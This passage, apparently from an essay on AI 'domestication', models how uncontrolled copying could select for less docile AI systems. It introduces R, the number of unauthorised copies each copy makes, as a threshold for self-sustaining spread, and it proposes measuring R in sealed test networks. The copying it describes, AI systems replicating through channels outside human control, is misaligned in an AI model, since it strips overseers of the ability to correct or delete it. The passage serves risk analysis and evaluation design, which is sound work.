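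Developers could lose control of selection gradually. If they favour docile models by a factor of 99 before release, and copying outside their control then favours less docile ones by 5% in each generation, the later selection outweighs the developers' after about 94 generations (ln 99/ln 1.05). That is roughly three months if each generation lasts a day, and nearly eight years if it lasts a month. Developers could delay the change by replacing the copies with freshly selected models, if they could still reach the copies.

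If AI systems copied themselves, the threshold would be more definite, as it is for the personas that users copy. It would depend on R, here the average number of new copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. If R stays above 1, a breeder scenario has become an ecosystem scenario, because the population can grow without anyone choosing to copy it and selection will favour whatever raises R further. Lo and Zhao call the end of human control over AI replication "decoupling". Their model also allows for systems that copy themselves through channels people don't control while the controls are still in place.

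Feral AI systems wouldn't lose their domesticated traits at once. A reader of Boudry's essay noted that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them. The biological review *Getting Back to Nature* notes that domestication can make animals and plants less able to thrive in the wild, though some still do. An AI system that developers had selected for docility might likewise survive poorly on its own, which would keep R low at first.

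Evaluators could estimate R by releasing agents into a sealed network with realistic defences and counting the copies. They should report the number, not just whether it is below 1, because if R is 0.9, a model only slightly better at copying itself could spread indefinitely.
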